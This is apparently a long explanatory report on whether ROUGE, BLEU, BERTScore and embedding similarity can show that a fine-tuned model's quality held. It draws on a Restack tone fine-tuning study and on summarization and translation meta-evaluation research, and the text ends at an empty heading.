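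Other evidence suggests that style doesn't explain everything. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets that require a sense of style, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. General-purpose embeddings did poorly. One popular model, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 40 out of 100 overall, compared with 51 for the best embeddings made for style and 36 for counting words like "the" and "instead of". If the embedding model in the Restack check is similarly weak on style, a new tone alone may not change its scores much.

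In two groups of runs in the Restack data, similarity and the share of conversational answers changed by very different amounts. Training gpt-4.1-mini on 100 examples raised its share of conversational answers from 45.6% to 90.1%, but its similarity stayed at 0.86. Six runs of the 1B model reached a similarity of 0.82 when only 43% to 49% of their answers were conversational, up from about 33%. That was half of the total rise in similarity, with only a small part of the total change in style. The pass mark may hide some of the change in style, because an answer whose Flesch score rises from 35 to 55 has become much easier to read but still doesn't count as conversational. Even so, something other than style probably contributed to the rise in similarity.

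### Answer length

Length is a good second candidate. Marquardt and Brule show how each model explains a software engineering term. They describe the untuned 1B model's answer as very verbose and cut it off partway through, while the fine-tuned version answers in a few sentences, like the references. The OpenAI models' answers were already short before fine-tuning, perhaps because the prompt for the untuned models asked for one to four sentences. This would explain why the OpenAI models gained only 0.02 while both Llama models gained 0.06.

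A long answer can be less similar to the reference because it usually contains material that the reference lacks, which pulls its embedding towards other topics. The embedding may also reflect length itself. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" 100 times each. The similarity between them rose from 0.06 to 0.42, although the repetition added no meaning. This is an extreme case, because they had trained their embedding model only on short questions.

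Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, ran a more realistic test with 20,000 Reddit comments. They cut every comment to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150, and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. The average rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150 with the embedding model BGE, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with all-mpnet-base-v2. Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, also found that length had little effect with a version of MiniLM.

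So some embedding models are sensitive to length and others are not, and none of these tests covers the embedding model used in the Restack check. The tests also changed the length of both texts together, whereas in the Restack check the references stayed the same and only the answers got shorter. Marquardt and Brule don't report answer lengths. Length is a plausible but untested explanation for part of the rise. Anyone with the answers could test it by comparing the models only on answers of similar length.

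Some of the rise could reflect a real gain in relevance, since a shorter, more direct answer may be better, especially in a spoken conversation. But as with ROUGE, the score can rise even when accuracy falls. If each new factual error lowered an answer's score by 0.02, as much as negation lowered the score of the sentence about the grants programme, an error in every second answer would lower the average by only 0.01, far less than the 0.06 that the 1B model gained.

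### Truth, confidence and safety

No step of the evaluation established whether an answer was true. The filter tested only reading ease, so the references are only as accurate as Gemini's reading of the passage and its later simplifications.

The questions were also poorly suited to detecting lost knowledge. They were closed-book, so the models had to answer without seeing the Wikipedia passage. Few small models are likely to know why Kinnard's pool closed. If the untuned 1B model already got most such questions wrong, it had little accuracy to lose, and it could forget a lot of common knowledge without scoring any worse.

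Training a model on obscure answers can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known before peaked at 93% early in training and fell to 78% as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The Restack training answers probably contain many facts that were new to the 1B model, and the model went through the answers five times.

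However, Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the damage, and Marquardt and Brule may have benefited from it by accident. When training changed only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the Qwen model kept 93% accuracy on the old facts but learned hardly any of the new ones. The LoRA adapters in the Restack study also changed only attention layers, though one passage of the paper seems to count the output layer among the trained parts as well. The 1B model may therefore have forgotten very little, but the similarity scores can't show whether it did. For the OpenAI models, even the training method is unknown.

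Fine-tuning could also have changed how confident the answers sound. A chatty answer may drop a "probably" that the longer version contained, or state a guess as casually as a fact. The study didn't measure calibration. It also didn't test harmful requests, so it offers no evidence about whether the models still refuse them. Neither gap is unusual for a study of tone, but readers who plan to put such a model on a customer telephone line could easily take "content quality" to include calibration and refusals.

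### What the check did establish

Marquardt and Brule had good reason to run a check, and theirs could have caught crude failures such as repetition or collapse. The average similarity didn't drop in any of the 92 runs, even at the highest learning rate. They kept the test questions out of training and reported the weaker runs as well as the good ones. Their main finding, that fine-tuning changes tone more reliably than a prompt, doesn't depend on the similarity scores.

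Nothing in the paper's data shows that the models got worse. The caption to its similarity chart says only that there is "no evidence for deteriorating model responses", which is fair if it refers to the evidence in the paper. The abstract presents this lack of evidence as confirmation that quality held. Restack has published the dataset and the fine-tuned 1B model, so other researchers can still test whether it did.

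## Do summaries that resemble their references stay faithful to the source?

Summaries are easier to check for invented content than the Restack answers, because even a reader who doesn't know the subject can mark whatever the source article doesn't support. Researchers also had large collections of reference summaries, and Lin had designed ROUGE to evaluate summaries. If resemblance to a reference protects against invented content in any task, it should do so in summarization.

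Much of this research predates large language models, and its error rates come from systems few people would use today. Its findings on the link between similarity and errors are still relevant because developers still fine-tune models on reference texts.

### Unsupported content in BBC summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC news articles. Each article's reference summary is the introductory sentence its journalist wrote. They picked 500 articles, collected summaries from four systems trained on XSum, and added the journalists' sentences. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked every phrase that the article didn't support.

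The annotators classed a hallucination as intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added something from outside it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan, his likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor. The name "Nigel" is extrinsic because it does not appear in the article.

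The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, higher than the average score of any system in the study. A correct summary, which said that Zac Goldsmith would contest the election, scored 66.7, so ROUGE ranked the two correctly.

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Contain a hallucination | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 30.0 | 74.3 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
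| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 30.9 | 75.2 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer without pretraining | 32.3 | 75.7 | 79.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S, a pretrained Transformer | 38.4 | 78.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Journalists' references | – | – | 76.9% | 23.1% | not checked |

A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. By that standard, the references were hallucinated about as often as the systems' summaries. Journalists often put a full name or a date in the opening sentence and don't repeat it further down. Maynez and colleagues assumed that such details in the references were true without checking them. The systems' additions were mostly false, and even for BertS2S, the best system, over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong.

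BertS2S had the highest similarity scores and was also the most faithful of the four systems. It scored six points higher in ROUGE-1 than the next system, but it was only slightly more faithful than PtGen, which had the lowest ROUGE-1.

Maynez and colleagues measured how well each metric tracked errors in individual summaries by calculating its Spearman correlation with the annotators' judgments. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

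| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |

The last two methods compare the summary with the article instead of the reference. The entailment model estimated how likely the summary was to follow from the article. It was trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles, but it still did more than twice as well as ROUGE. The question-answering method generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gave the same answers. Despite using the article, it did worst of all the methods, partly because its questions could cover a correct detail in a summary and miss the invented one next to it.

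*Neural Text Summarization* (2019) had already reported weak correlations between ROUGE and human judgment, using 13 systems and 100 articles. Averages over hundreds of summaries are less noisy than individual scores, but they may still fail to distinguish two systems that differ only slightly.

### A more faithful system with a lower ROUGE score

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to choose one of the four systems' summaries for each article, taking the one the model scored as most likely to follow from the article. The annotators had already judged every candidate, so the effect on faithfulness was easy to measure.

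| Method | ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use BertS2S | 38.4 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Choose by entailment | 35.9 | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| Choose by entailment, after training on the annotations | 37.3 | 31.7% | 38.8% |

Choosing summaries by entailment made them more faithful but lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.5 points. A developer who required ROUGE not to fall would have rejected the improvement.

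Part of that fall arose because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S, so any method that sometimes chose their summaries was likely to lower the average. When Maynez and colleagues trained the entailment model further on the annotators' judgments, the method recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE with no loss of faithfulness. A more faithful system therefore need not score much lower on ROUGE, but even this version would fail a test that allowed no drop.

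### Fine-tuning that raised both ROUGE and errors

Choosing among finished summaries doesn't involve training the summarizer. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) came closer to the developer's situation by following models through fine-tuning. Among the models they fine-tuned was BART, a pretrained model often used for summarization at the time. They trained it on XSum, saved copies along the way, and had each copy summarize 800 articles outside the training set. They expected most errors to appear early and to decrease with longer training.

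Errors gradually became more common during training, while ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 a tenth of the way through to 44.7 at the end, so a developer choosing between those two versions by ROUGE would have picked the less faithful one.

The likely cause is the way such models learn from references. During training, the model predicts the reference one word at a time, and each word adds a penalty, or loss, to the total:

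loss for a word = −log p(word | article, earlier words of the reference)

The model soon learns to give a high probability to the correct word when the article supports it. In a story about a suspect package at a politician's office, BART learned to predict "package" early. It learned "Party", which the article didn't support, much later. Once the loss on supported words is low, most of the remaining loss comes from details that the article doesn't contain. The model can reduce that loss only by getting better at guessing, for example by learning which names and dates usually appear in such stories. It then makes similar guesses when it summarizes new articles.

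ROUGE can reward these guesses even when they are wrong. In another XSum example, the reference describes Jack Lam as a "Bristol flanker" who "has signed a new two-year contract with the Championship club until 2018". The article doesn't mention his first name, the Championship or 2018. Consider two invented summaries:

| Summary | Words shared with the 16-word reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
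| Bristol player Lam has signed a new contract with the club. | 10 of 11 | 0.74 |
| Bristol flanker Tom Lam has signed a new two-year contract with the Premiership club until 2019. | 13 of 16 | 0.81 |

The cautious summary loses points for leaving out details that aren't in the source. The other summary has the wrong first name, league and year, but it scores higher because it follows the pattern of the reference.

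To test their explanation, Goyal and colleagues trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 while ignoring the half of the words with the highest loss. The error rate fell, while ROUGE remained comparable to that of a normally trained model. This supports the idea that training on the hardest words in the references taught the model to invent details. It also means two models with similar ROUGE scores can differ in faithfulness.

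The study's main weakness is that it used another model, rather than people, to identify sentences with errors. Goyal and colleagues plot the error rates without giving exact figures, so the size of the increase is hard to state. They call the errors "factual", but the model checked summaries only against the article, so a correct guess at Lam's first name would count as an error.

The result also depends on the dataset. By their account, about 70% of XSum's training references contain unsupported content. They also tested CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, which don't have this problem. On those datasets, errors depended mostly on how much the model copied from the article, and less copying led to more errors. Reduced copying can't explain the later rise in errors on XSum, because BART's copying there had levelled off after about a tenth of the training.

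Developers should therefore worry most when their references contain details that the prompt doesn't supply. The closed-book training answers in the Restack study are an extreme case.

### Comparing the summary with the source

If the reference is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to compare the summary with the source, using the same metric. In *FFCI*, Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) tried this on the 2,000 system summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The table shows Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their ranks, with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness.

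| Metric | Compared with the reference | Compared with the whole article | Compared with the best-matching sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.199 | −0.047 | 0.361 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.116 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| BERTScore, recommended settings | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.178 |
| BERTScore, settings chosen on these summaries | – | – | 0.476 |

Comparing the summary with the whole article mostly failed, probably because of the difference in length. A 20-word summary that takes all its words from a 400-word article has a ROUGE-1 F1 of only about 0.10, and a longer summary can score higher without being more faithful. Koto and colleagues got better results by comparing each summary sentence with each article sentence and averaging the best matches, using the top two for ROUGE and the top three for BERTScore, since a summary sentence may combine facts from several places.

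With this method, ROUGE-1's Spearman correlation also rose from 0.199 to 0.361, closing about 70% of the gap between reference-based ROUGE and the entailment model. Much of ROUGE's weakness in this test therefore came from comparing summaries with the reference.

The 0.476 for BERTScore is probably too high. BERTScore uses embeddings from one layer of a language model. Koto and colleagues tried 19 models and chose the model and layer whose scores agreed best with the annotators on these same summaries. They recommend further tests on other data.

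They also tested FactCC, a model that other researchers had trained to spot inconsistent summaries using artificial errors such as swapped names and negated sentences. On the real summaries, its correlation with faithfulness was only 0.042. Training on artificial errors evidently did little to help it detect the mistakes these systems made.

ROUGE did much better at measuring how much content a summary shares with its reference, which is what Lin designed it to do. Koto and colleagues had people judge how much of each summary's content also appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's content appeared in the summary. For summaries from two systems on two datasets, ROUGE-1 scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.62 with the first judgment and 0.48 to 0.64 with the second. So ROUGE is a fair indicator of whether a system selected the same content as the reference, but a much weaker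 indicator of whether that content is faithful to the source.

### Different errors in different datasets

A single correlation does not distinguish between kinds of error in unfaithful summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced a more detailed test set, in which people labeled the kinds of error in 2,250 model-generated summaries, 1,250 from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum. FRANK sorts errors into three groups, illustrated here with the sentence about the pool that closed in 1967, a year after its owner died.

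| Group | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Who did what, when or where | The pool closed in 1976. |
| Discourse | How statements connect, or what a pronoun refers to | The owner died because the pool closed. |
| Content verifiability | The source gives no way to check the claim | The pool closed after a flood. |

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used FRANK to test three automatic measures of faithfulness, including a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the article. All three generally did worst on discourse errors, though the BERTScore version had some success with them on XSum and with semantic frame errors on CNN/DailyMail. A developer therefore can't assume that a metric that catches one kind of error in news summaries will catch the same kind in customer service answers.

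Combining datasets can also make a metric look better than it is. Suppose that summaries in one collection copy a lot from their sources, which makes them both more faithful and more similar to their references. The metric will then correlate with faithfulness across the combined data, even if it can't tell faithful from unfaithful summaries within either collection. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023) follows FRANK in using partial correlations to reduce this problem. With M for the metric, F for faithfulness and D for the dataset, the partial correlation is

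(r_MF − r_MD × r_FD) / √((1 − r_MD²)(1 − r_FD²))

If the metric and faithfulness correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.6 with the dataset, their partial correlation controlling for the dataset is only 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent agreement would come from the difference between the datasets.

The human judgments also need care. In *SummEval*, Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) tested 14 metrics on CNN/DailyMail summaries and collected ratings from experts and crowd workers. The version of the data in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) has 1,700 summaries, each rated by three experts for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency here means agreement with the source, so it corresponds to faithfulness.

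According to Koto and colleagues, the crowd workers' ratings in SummEval were so inconsistent that the study based its findings on the experts' ratings alone, and faithfulness to the source was particularly hard to judge. Marking unsupported phrases, as the XSum annotators did, is easier than scoring a whole summary from 1 to 5. A developer who wants to test a metric against human judgments would do well to use that method.

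### What has changed with large language models

In the older studies, researchers trained nearly every system on the references they later used for scoring. Today's large language models can summarize from a prompt alone, without first learning one newsroom's habits. They also make fewer errors, and in some datasets their summaries are now more faithful than the references.

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, compared seven summarizers on 6,370 BBC articles from XL-Sum, a newer collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo split each summary into separate facts and checked them against the article. It classified 85% to 90% of the facts in the machine summaries as consistent with the article, but 69% of those in the BBC reference summaries.

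To test the method, Gilhuly and Shahzad also had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the facts against the summaries it had taken them from. Every fact should have passed, but only 87% to 94% did, depending on who or what had written the summary. Errors of that size make it hard to rank the seven summarizers, whose scores were close together, but they are too small to explain why the references did so much worse.

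The XL-Sum references score low because BBC journalists write an opening to attract readers, and it can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. When Gilhuly and Shahzad applied the same check to a set of better human-written news summaries, 86% of the facts passed, about the same share as for the models' summaries. They conclude that scoring models with ROUGE or BERTScore against the XL-Sum references has no value.

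More recently, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that human references had higher factuality scores than summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The five datasets covered Chinese novels, science news, general news, research talks and European Union law. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them against both the source and web pages. The average margins ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

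Liu and colleagues then repeated the check without the web pages. Human summaries kept a lead of about 0.06 on four of the datasets, but on science news they scored 0.69 while the models averaged 0.74. Science journalists explain research to the public, so they add background that the original paper leaves out. The web pages supported much of that background, but it counted as unsupported when checked against the paper alone.

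All four methods used GPT-5.4 as the checker, so its systematic errors affect all of them. Human raters also judged the human summaries more faithful, though they found the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries more coherent. When Liu and colleagues had crowd workers write 120 new summaries without AI tools, the human summaries' lead in faithfulness grew.

The two studies used different models and checks, so their results don't conflict. They show that the quality of references depends heavily on why somebody wrote them. A developer can assess that quality by checking a sample of references against their sources before using them for training or scoring.

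The conflict between ROUGE and faithfulness also persists in newer models. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had four models write pairs of similar summaries. They scored each summary against its source with two automatic metrics, and when both metrics gave the same summary the higher score, they trained the model to favour it. They did this with each model on XSum and on a collection of Reddit posts, which gave eight comparisons.

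In all eight cases, faithfulness rose and ROUGE-L fell. The largest change was for BART on XSum. Its score on AlignScore, a model that judges whether a source supports a text, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while its ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. Before any of this training, a Llama 3.2 model that had not trained on the XSum references scored 86.1 on AlignScore but only 19.2 on ROUGE-L. Judged by ROUGE-L, it would have looked much worse than the original BART.

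AlignScore is similar to one of the metrics that Ye and colleagues used for training, so part of the gain could come from the models learning to score well on such metrics. A second consistency model, FactCC, also gave higher scores in all eight cases, although Koto and colleagues had found it unreliable on XSum. Human annotators would have to confirm the size of the improvement.

### Why the reference still has a use

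Replacing ROUGE with an entailment score can reward copying. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article's first sentence always follows from the article, so a system that only copied that sentence would get an excellent entailment score. They therefore advise combining entailment with a reference-based metric such as ROUGE.

Koto and colleagues scored several XSum systems, and a method that always copies the source's first sentence, for faithfulness and coverage. The faithfulness score compares the summary with the best-matching sentences in the source, and the coverage score measures how much of the reference's content the summary includes.

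| Method | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first sentence | 16.3 | 90.3 | 50.1 |
| PtGen | 29.7 | 85.2 | 57.1 |
| BART | 45.1 | 86.6 | 69.0 |
| PEGASUS, another pretrained model | 47.2 | 86.5 | 69.5 |

Copying the source gets the highest score for faithfulness and the lowest for everything else. ROUGE detects it immediately. Fine-tuning could encourage this behavior. For example, a model trained to avoid unsupported claims might copy the source or leave out anything difficult.

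Ye and colleagues had a small OpenAI model compare their models' new summaries with the old ones for overall quality, and it chose the old ones more often in seven of the eight cases. The old summaries contained more detail, some of which Ye and colleagues considered unnecessary. The fall in ROUGE may therefore reflect a real loss of content as well as a departure from flawed references.

Today's claim checkers, which test an answer's statements one at a time, have the same gap, since an answer with a single safe statement can get a perfect score. A developer who uses both kinds of measurement should set a separate pass mark for each, because if the two scores were averaged, a rise in ROUGE like the one during BART's fine-tuning could offset the loss of faithfulness.

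## Can a metric tell two nearly equal models apart?

The weak correlations between ROUGE and faithfulness on XSum were measured on individual summaries. A developer checking a fine-tuned model only needs to compare two averages reliably, and a metric that is unreliable for single answers could still work for that. Researchers have tested this extensively, mostly on translations and summaries.

### Single outputs, whole systems and pairs

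Meta-evaluation means testing a metric, usually by comparing its scores with human judgments. An output-level correlation treats each summary or translation as a separate point. A system-level correlation first averages the metric's scores and the human ratings over each system's outputs, so each system becomes one point.

Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose chance differences in wording move each answer's score by about 0.15 in either direction. Over 1,000 answers, their effect on the average shrinks to about 0.005. But if one model gains 0.03 on every answer because it writes in the style of the references, its average is 0.03 higher no matter how many answers the developer adds.

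Developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore proposed a simpler measure:

pairwise accuracy = pairs that the metric and humans rank the same way ÷ all pairs

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Some studies instead report Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs ranked the same minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total. If there are no ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so a τ of 0 means the metric does no better than guessing.

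### How very different systems inflate a correlation

Here are ten invented systems, with average human ratings and metric scores.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 20 | 28 | 35 | 43 | 50 | 58 | 65 | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Metric score | 15 | 13 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 27 | 37 | 43 | 44 | 43 |

The metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings is 0.97 over all ten models, but exactly 0 over the best three, H, I and J. The metric correctly ranks all 36 pairs whose human ratings differ by more than eight points, but only four of the nine closer pairs. The high overall correlation therefore doesn't help someone choose between I and J.

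This happens with real systems too. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people rate the competing systems, and researchers use the ratings to test metrics. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated the 2019 correlations between metric scores and human ratings after removing outliers, meaning systems whose human ratings were far from the median. For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the embeddings of a translation with those of the original text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of it had come from giving very bad systems low scores.

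An outlier system can also lower a metric's correlation with human judgments. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed a single system. For Lithuanian to English, most metrics correlated well with or without the outlier. They also warn against reading much into correlations over a handful of systems, where small accidents decide the result. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with humans on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four.

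In a comparison of 1,362 pairs of systems, BLEU differences of one or two points, the size that most papers reported, corresponded to real improvements only about half the time. More than half of the wrong decisions made with any one of the five metrics were also made with the other four, so using several metrics would have helped less than one might expect. If ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore all hold steady after fine-tuning, a developer therefore has fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

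### ROUGE on close pairs of summarizers

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, asked how well metrics do on the comparisons researchers actually make. They surveyed 23 papers that proposed new summarizers for CNN/DailyMail. On average, the best system beat the runner-up by 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 100. The usual tests of ROUGE also include pairs five or ten points apart, which are much easier to rank.

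The human judgments came from two collections, SummEval, which covers 16 systems, and REALSumm, which covers 25, with 100 judged summaries per system. The human scores measured whether a summary contained the important content, so this was an easier test for ROUGE than a test of faithfulness would have been.

Deutsch and colleagues made two changes to the usual calculation. One was to compute each system's metric score on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 that people had judged. This cut the variance of the scores by about 99% and narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations, by 51% on average for SummEval and 16% for REALSumm. Before this change, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have been useless or very good.

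They also recalculated the correlations using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores.

| Metric and dataset | Pairs included | Kendall's τ | Same τ for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.0 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | Closest 20% | 0.42 | 0.77 |

If there were no ties, ROUGE's τ of 0.08 would mean that it scored the better system higher 54% of the time. BERTScore's τ of 0.42 would mean 71%, which is useful but far too low to certify that a model's quality is intact.

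These figures are uncertain. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about a fifth of those are within half a ROUGE point, so the 0.08 amounts to roughly 13 correct rankings out of 24. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The human rankings are also uncertain. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two random samples of judged articles and ranked the systems on each, the two human rankings agreed only up to a τ of about 0.8 to 0.85. If people can't reliably say which of two systems is better, no metric can reliably agree with them. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the near-zero figures their best estimates. The evidence doesn't show that ROUGE works on close pairs, though it doesn't prove that ROUGE is useless on them.

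They also point out that metrics can guide a field even if many individual comparisons are wrong. If researchers keep choosing the higher-scoring system, quality should rise on average over the years. This helps little when a developer has one model to release, because that decision depends on a single comparison that could be wrong.

### How large a gap has to be

Translation researchers have much more data. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft compared 3,344 pairs of systems, using scores from 0 to 100 that bilingual raters had given translations without seeing a reference. The human ratings differed by a statistically significant amount in about half the pairs. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

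| Metric | Accuracy on all pairs | Significant human difference (1,717 pairs) | No significant difference (1,627 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 70% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 65% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 64% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 60% |

Automatic metrics work best when people can clearly tell two systems apart. In those cases, COMET, which is trained on human ratings, ranked the two correctly 96.5% of the time, and even BERTScore was right 92% of the time. Accuracy was much lower where people saw no clear difference, but part of that drop is unavoidable because the human ranking of those pairs may itself be due to chance.

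BLEU's mistakes included pairs with more than a tiny gap in scores. It gave the worse system the higher score in 203 of the pairs where human ratings differed significantly, and in half of those 203 the BLEU scores were at least 1.3 points apart.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to 6,530 pairs and estimated how large a gap in metric scores must be before humans are likely to agree with the metric.

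| Agreement with humans | BLEU gap | BLEURT-20 gap | COMET-22 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never reached | 1.73 | 0.94 |

A larger test set does not change these thresholds. It makes a small gap statistically significant, but people are no more likely to notice the difference. The thresholds also apply only to translation, and hardly any of the systems were large language models. A developer who uses cosine similarity on customer service answers would need a similar table for that metric and task to know how likely people are to notice a gap of 0.02.

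Metrics rank newer systems less accurately. BLEU ranked 73.9% of the pairs from 2019–2021 correctly but only 61.3% of those from 2022–2023, and COMET-22 dropped from 81.5% to 71.1%. Kocmi and Zouhar's team suggest possible reasons: newer systems may be closer in quality, the texts covered more domains, and the rating procedure changed.

### Why a fine-tuned model is a hard case

A model and its fine-tuned version are usually a close pair. They share nearly all of their training, and the developer hopes that fine-tuning hasn't changed quality. If it hasn't, the metric gap should be near zero, where its direction is least informative about which model people would prefer.

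However, in the same Microsoft data, metrics were better at comparing a system with its own improved version than at comparing systems from different teams. When two systems differed by two BLEU points, humans agreed with BLEU about 90% of the time for related systems and about 55% for unrelated ones. A fine-tuned model is related to its base model, so perhaps metrics are more reliable for comparing the two.

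However, the way Microsoft developed its systems probably inflated the 90%. According to *To Ship or Not to Ship*, its developers used BLEU to choose which new models to send to human raters, so models that people would have preferred but that scored lower on BLEU never entered the data. Among 161 pairs of successive Microsoft models with a significant human difference, BLEU was right 99.4% of the time and COMET 98.1%. In 246 comparisons with outside systems, where BLEU had not been used to preselect the candidates, BLEU was right 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. The Microsoft researchers suspect that BLEU had led them to reject better models, though they call the evidence indirect. The larger 2024 collection includes the earlier data, so the same selection probably affects it.

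Narrow fine-tuning also differs from ordinary development in what it changes. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that unrelated systems are harder to compare because they differ in style as well as in errors. A model fine-tuned for tone is built from the base model, but its answers differ in style throughout, so comparing the two with a metric may be more like comparing unrelated systems. None of these studies tested this directly.

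### The 2025 translation results

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models closer to current ones. The competition covered 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems each, and the organizers deliberately chose difficult texts. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references. Its last column shows how often a metric agreed with humans about two translations of the same text, including ties.

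| Metric | Comparing two systems | Comparing two translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge, no reference | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| YiSi-1, embedding similarity | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| BERTScore | 77.2% | 55.3% |
| BLEU | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| COMET-22 | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| Control that sees only the translation | 57.3% | 49.4% |

The similarity metrics did unexpectedly well. BERTScore and BLEU beat COMET-22 at comparing systems, although COMET-22 had beaten them in the Microsoft data. They also beat GPT-4.1 at comparing single translations. Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they mention some possible reasons, including harder and longer texts, fewer texts per language, and a wider range of languages and quality. A wider range of quality would make systems easier to rank, as in the invented table.

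Another likely reason is that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on learned metrics. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with a selected set of systems to examine this, COMET-22's score on a closely related measure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. The organizers had similarly warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their ranking, which was based on automatic metrics, might favor systems that use such metrics to choose among several candidate translations. The official ranking relied on human judgment instead.

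Fine-tuning on reference answers gives a model a similar advantage on ROUGE, even if the developer doesn't intend it. If ROUGE's accuracy was measured on systems without that advantage, it overstates how far the developer can trust the comparison.

Even GPT-4.1, at 84.9% accuracy, ranks about one pair in seven wrongly, averaged over easy and hard pairs. The organizers of the field's main competition know these metrics well, but they still pay human judges to decide the winner.

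### What the human ratings covered

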